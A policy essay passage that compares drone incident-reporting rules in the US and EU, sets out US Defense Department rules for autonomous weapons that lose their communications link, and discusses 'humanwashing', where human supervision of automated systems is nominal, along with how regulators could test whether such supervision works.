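Unlike the operator's screen and the company's own log, a report to the authorities lets a regulator compare companies and find faults that several of them share. The main duties for drones are as follows.

| Rule | What the operator must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107, in force | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone | 10 days |
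| Part 108, proposed | Emergency deviations from the rules and safety events | 10 days |
| Part 108, proposed | Security incidents | 96 hours |
| Part 108, proposed | Combined flight data | Every month |
| European Union, in force | Events that pose a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours |

For drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, the European duty covers only events that kill or seriously injure someone or that involve a crewed aircraft. For ships, existing treaties require the country whose flag a ship flies to investigate the most serious accidents and send its findings to the IMO.

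The law firm Crowell & Moring gives a fuller list of reportable events for Part 108, including unplanned landings, loss of control, failures of automated data services and property damage above $500. The list goes well beyond Part 107. If a faulty traffic service failed to deliver notices of no-fly zones, the FAA could learn of it before a drone hit anything.

Even so, none of these events clearly covers a drone that requests approval, gets no answer, brakes by itself and later completes its delivery, because it has not lost control, landed or damaged anything. The flight data might show that it stopped for four minutes but not that its coordinator was busy with 19 other drones. A company could therefore miss a quarter of its approval deadlines for months and might not have to tell the FAA until a fallback manoeuvre failed.

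Reporting every hover would overwhelm the regulator with harmless events. It would take little effort to report each month how many requests the drones sent, how many answers came too late, and what the drones did in those cases.

### Weapons that lose contact

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

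The 2012 text covers lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and the communications link fails or deteriorates, the weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself. It may still complete an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already chosen.

Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. These weapons must be designed to finish an engagement within the time that the commander and operator intended, and the 2023 revision adds limits on area. A weapon that can't meet these limits must stop or ask the operator for further input, so it has to stop if its link is down.

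An armed drone that loses contact may therefore be allowed to turn away from a storm or fly home, but not to attack a vehicle it has just detected. One reason is that holding fire usually leaves everyone as they were, and a commander can order the attack later if it is still justified, whereas a delivery drone that does nothing enters the no-fly zone.

When entering the no-fly zone was 20 times as bad as a needless diversion, the threshold for turning away was 4.8 per cent. By the same rule, if a mistaken strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the weapon should hold fire unless the target is more than 95.2 per cent likely to be legitimate.

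The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Those judgements depend on the circumstances of the attack, so a high score from target-recognition software doesn't settle them.

The contrast is weaker in defence against incoming missiles, where doing nothing can kill the people under attack. The directive makes special provision for weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, as long as a person supervises the weapon and it does not select people as targets. This kind of defence can still kill the wrong people, as it did when the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. Protective turns can also do harm, so the main concern with both kinds of action is whether somebody can correct a mistake before it does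 serious harm.

### Oversight in name only

A company can meet a requirement for human supervision by putting someone at a desk. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for the misleading use of the phrase "human in the loop". They cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed software and let the agencies that use it avoid responsibility.

The law can encourage organisations to give people a minor role in automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European data-protection rights apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing. An organisation that gives a person even a small part in the process may therefore have fewer obligations to the people affected.

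They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to lower performance where the AI was better than the people, but the combination gained where the people were better. These findings count against the assumption that a human check always helps. However, average performance is a poor measure of a safety check, whose main value may lie in preventing one disaster in thousands of decisions.

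A supervised drone has a real control loop, unlike the decision software that Wilson and colleagues mainly criticise, but its operator can drop out of it. If an operator supervises so many drones that answers routinely arrive after the last safe moment, the autopilot makes the urgent decisions, even though the company can truthfully say that a trained person supervises every flight.

One reply is that a person can control a machine without approving each action as it happens. An operator who chooses a holding area before take-off has decided what the drone will do if nobody answers. A reviewer who gets a faulty rule corrected changes how the whole fleet will behave next month. When a drone is 17 seconds from a boundary, this kind of control may be more useful than a veto that nobody has time to use.

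The reply is correct but incomplete, because advance limits and later review can also be nominal. An operator who accepts a holding area by clicking through a setup screen exercises no more control than one who approves a detour without reading it. A review changes nothing if the reviewer has no authority to alter the software or ground the fleet. Neither control can address a hazard that appears during the flight, such as a swimmer in the reservoir. Companies should therefore say exactly what a person decided and when, for instance that the operator approved the holding area at 09:00 and that nobody approved the drone's decision to go there at 14:02.

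Regulators could also test whether supervision works. Suppose a company's drones send 1,000 requests in a month and 260 answers arrive too late. The autopilot decided those 260 cases, even if the company's manual requires human approval. The company could check the other 740 by mixing 20 flawed detours into its coordinators' simulator training. If they approve 15 of the 20, most of the approvals in the log are weak evidence that anyone examined the route.
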